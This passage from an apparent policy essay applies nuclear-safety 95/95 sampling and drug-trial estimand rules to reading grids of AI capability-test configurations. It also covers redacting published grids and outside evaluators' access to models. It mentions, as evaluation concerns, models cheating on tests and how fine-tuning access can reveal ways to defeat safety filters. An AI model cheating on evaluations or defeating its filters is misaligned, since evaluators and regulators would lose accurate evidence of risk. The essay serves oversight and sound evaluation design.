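Nuclear regulators faced a similar choice between one cautious calculation and a distribution of realistic ones. When a reactor loses cooling water, the metal cladding around the fuel heats up, and American rules limit the cladding to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers can't cause a real accident to test this, so they simulate one. The original rules prescribed pessimistic assumptions for the simulation. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also began to accept "best-estimate" simulations, as long as the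 applicant quantified the uncertainty and showed a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits.

Applicants often use a 95/95 criterion, which means 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible outcomes are within the limit. The calculation is surprisingly short. The engineers assign a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as the heat from the fuel. They draw a random value for each input, run the simulation, and repeat. Each run has a 95 percent chance of falling below the 95th percentile of all possible outcomes. The chance that n independent runs all fall below it is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one lies above it is

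1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 59 random runs, the chance that the highest result exceeds the distribution's 95th percentile is 95.2 percent. With 58 it is 94.9 percent, so 59 is the smallest number of runs that gives at least 95 percent. If the highest temperature in 59 random runs is below 2,200°F, the reactor meets the criterion, and the engineers don't need to know the shape of the distribution.

This formula doesn't work for a grid, even though both methods look at the highest result, because nobody drew the grid's configurations at random. With 36 configurations, a developer could use the formula to claim 84 percent confidence that its best score exceeds what 95 percent of attackers could achieve, but the claim would be meaningless. Engineers can estimate how reactor inputs vary from physical measurements, but there is no comparable data on how attackers set up models. Pipe breaks also aren't deliberate,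 whereas attackers look for the worst case.

The method does fit two narrower problems in AI testing. First, repeated runs of one configuration are random draws, so if a model fails at a task in all 59 independent runs, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its success rate with that configuration is below 5 percent. Second, a developer could draw 59 configurations at random from its customers' actual use and run the tests in each. Apart from noise in the scores, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the highest score exceeds the scores of at least 95 percent of customers' configurations. This would be useful for judging ordinary accidents, though not deliberate misuse.

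The two nuclear options also resemble the choice between fixed protocols and score distributions in AI evaluation. The older option is a fixed protocol that the regulator made deliberately harsh, and the newer one is a distribution with a rule for reading it. Applicants may use either, but both must meet the same limit, which was set before anyone ran a simulation.

### What drug regulators do with many analyses

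Drug regulators often receive several analyses of one trial, but they don't decide by counting how many agree. ICH E9(R1), a 2019 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, asks companies to define a trial's main estimand before choosing how to calculate it. Sensitivity analyses then check whether the result for the same estimand holds up under different assumptions. Other analyses that help readers understand the treatment are supplementary and carry less weight.

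The guideline was partly a response to confusion between analyses that estimate different effects. If some patients in a painkiller trial also take a second painkiller, one analysis could include their results anyway, which estimates the effect of prescribing the drug in real life. Another could estimate what would have happened if the second painkiller had not been available. Collecting more data would not make the two estimates agree.

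The guideline describes an estimand by five attributes, and each has a rough equivalent in a capability test.

| Attribute in a drug trial | Equivalent in a capability test |
|---|---|
| Treatment | The model and the configurations the actor could arrange |
| Population | The kind of tasks, such as attacks on small company networks |
| Variable measured on each patient | Whether the model solves the task |
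| Events that interfere after treatment starts | Refusals, crashes and cheating, and how to count them |
| Summary across the population | The highest score over the available configurations |

For the invented grid, the main estimand might be the highest success rate that a skilled individual could reach for $100 per target. A sensitivity analysis could exclude crashed runs or replace the judge that scores the answers, while keeping the same actor. The median over all 36 configurations would be supplementary at best, as would the highest score with fine-tuning. If the developer later offered fine-tuning, the main estimand would have to change.

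This structure lets a regulator act when results conflict. If the main result is 51 percent and a sensitivity analysis gives 47, the conclusion is fragile, and the regulator can ask for more tasks or a better judge. If the main result is 51 percent and the median is 40.5, there is no conflict. The comparison with drug trials is imperfect because a drug company usually wants to show a large effect, while a developer near a threshold wants to show a small one. A cautious analysis therefore lowers the estimate in a drug trial but raises it in a capability test.

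### Would a distribution give developers more room to argue?

A single official score leaves a developer less to negotiate than a distribution does. If a model crosses the threshold in 6 of 36 configurations, its developer can say that it passed in the other 30 and hire experts to explain why each of the six is unrealistic. A regulator with few technical staff might give up trying to contest those arguments.

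The reading rule removes most of that room for argument, because it considers only the highest score and ignores the other 30 configurations. A dispute about the individual spending $100 would be about whether such a person could really combine the scaffold, prompt and ten attempts used in the highest-scoring configuration. Both sides can test this by asking a competent outsider to try. A fixed protocol that scored 51 percent would face the same objection about realism.

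Some of the argument would move to an earlier stage, with developers lobbying over the actor's budget, the margin and the list of scaffolds. That would still be an improvement, because they wouldn't yet know for certain which choices would help them, although a developer that had tested the model privately would have a good idea.

### Won't officials reduce it to one number anyway?

A regulator will reduce the distribution to a yes or a no, because a threshold requires one. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the chairs who led the drafting of that part of the Code. They wrote that AI Office staff constantly have to meet urgent deadlines, and recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. Few of those people will have time to study a plot of 432 configurations.

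But the full grid becomes useful after the yes-or-no decision. From a score of 58 percent alone, the regulator would know that safeguards are necessary, but not which ones. The grid shows that keeping fine-tuning closed and the weights secure deals with five of the six configurations over the threshold. The sixth depends on repeated attempts. If the developer could limit those, the highest remaining score would be 45 percent, which is below the threshold but still on the line with a 5-point margin. An attacker could get around a limit by opening several accounts, so the regulator would want evidence that the limit works.

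Unlike a single passing score, the grid also shows when to reassess the model. Under the Code, developers must update their Model Report if their reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold, for instance because the model has gained tools or a larger compute budget. If the grid shows that the model stays under the threshold only with the middle scaffold or weaker, the release of a strong public scaffold is an obvious trigger for an update.

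### Could publishing the grid help attackers?

Publishing a complete grid would save an attacker the search for the best configuration, a large saving if the tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Removing the software and prompts helps, but an attacker can still learn from labels such as "fine-tuning" or "repeated attempts" which methods to try first.

Under the Code, developers must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report, except where national security law requires redactions. Where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, they also publish a summary, which may omit details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. For a grid, the regulator could receive every score, scaffold, prompt and transcript. The public could get the reading rule, the verdict, the number of configurations on each dimension, and the highest score rounded to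 the nearest 10 points. Readers could then check whether the developer followed its rule without being able to reconstruct the best configuration.

Someone outside the company still has to check whether the developer's strongest scaffold was any good. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outsiders. At the lowest, they can query the model and have minimal information about it. At the middle level, they have substantial information and limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. At the highest, they have full access, including fine-tuning. An auditor would need the highest level to re-run the fine-tuned half of the invented grid.

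More access makes leaks more damaging. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat them, and one who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms. They also report that outside evaluators get more time with a model than they used to, but still days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. In less than a week, an auditor could re-run a few configurations from a grid, but would hardly have time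 to build a better scaffold to see whether the highest score was too low.
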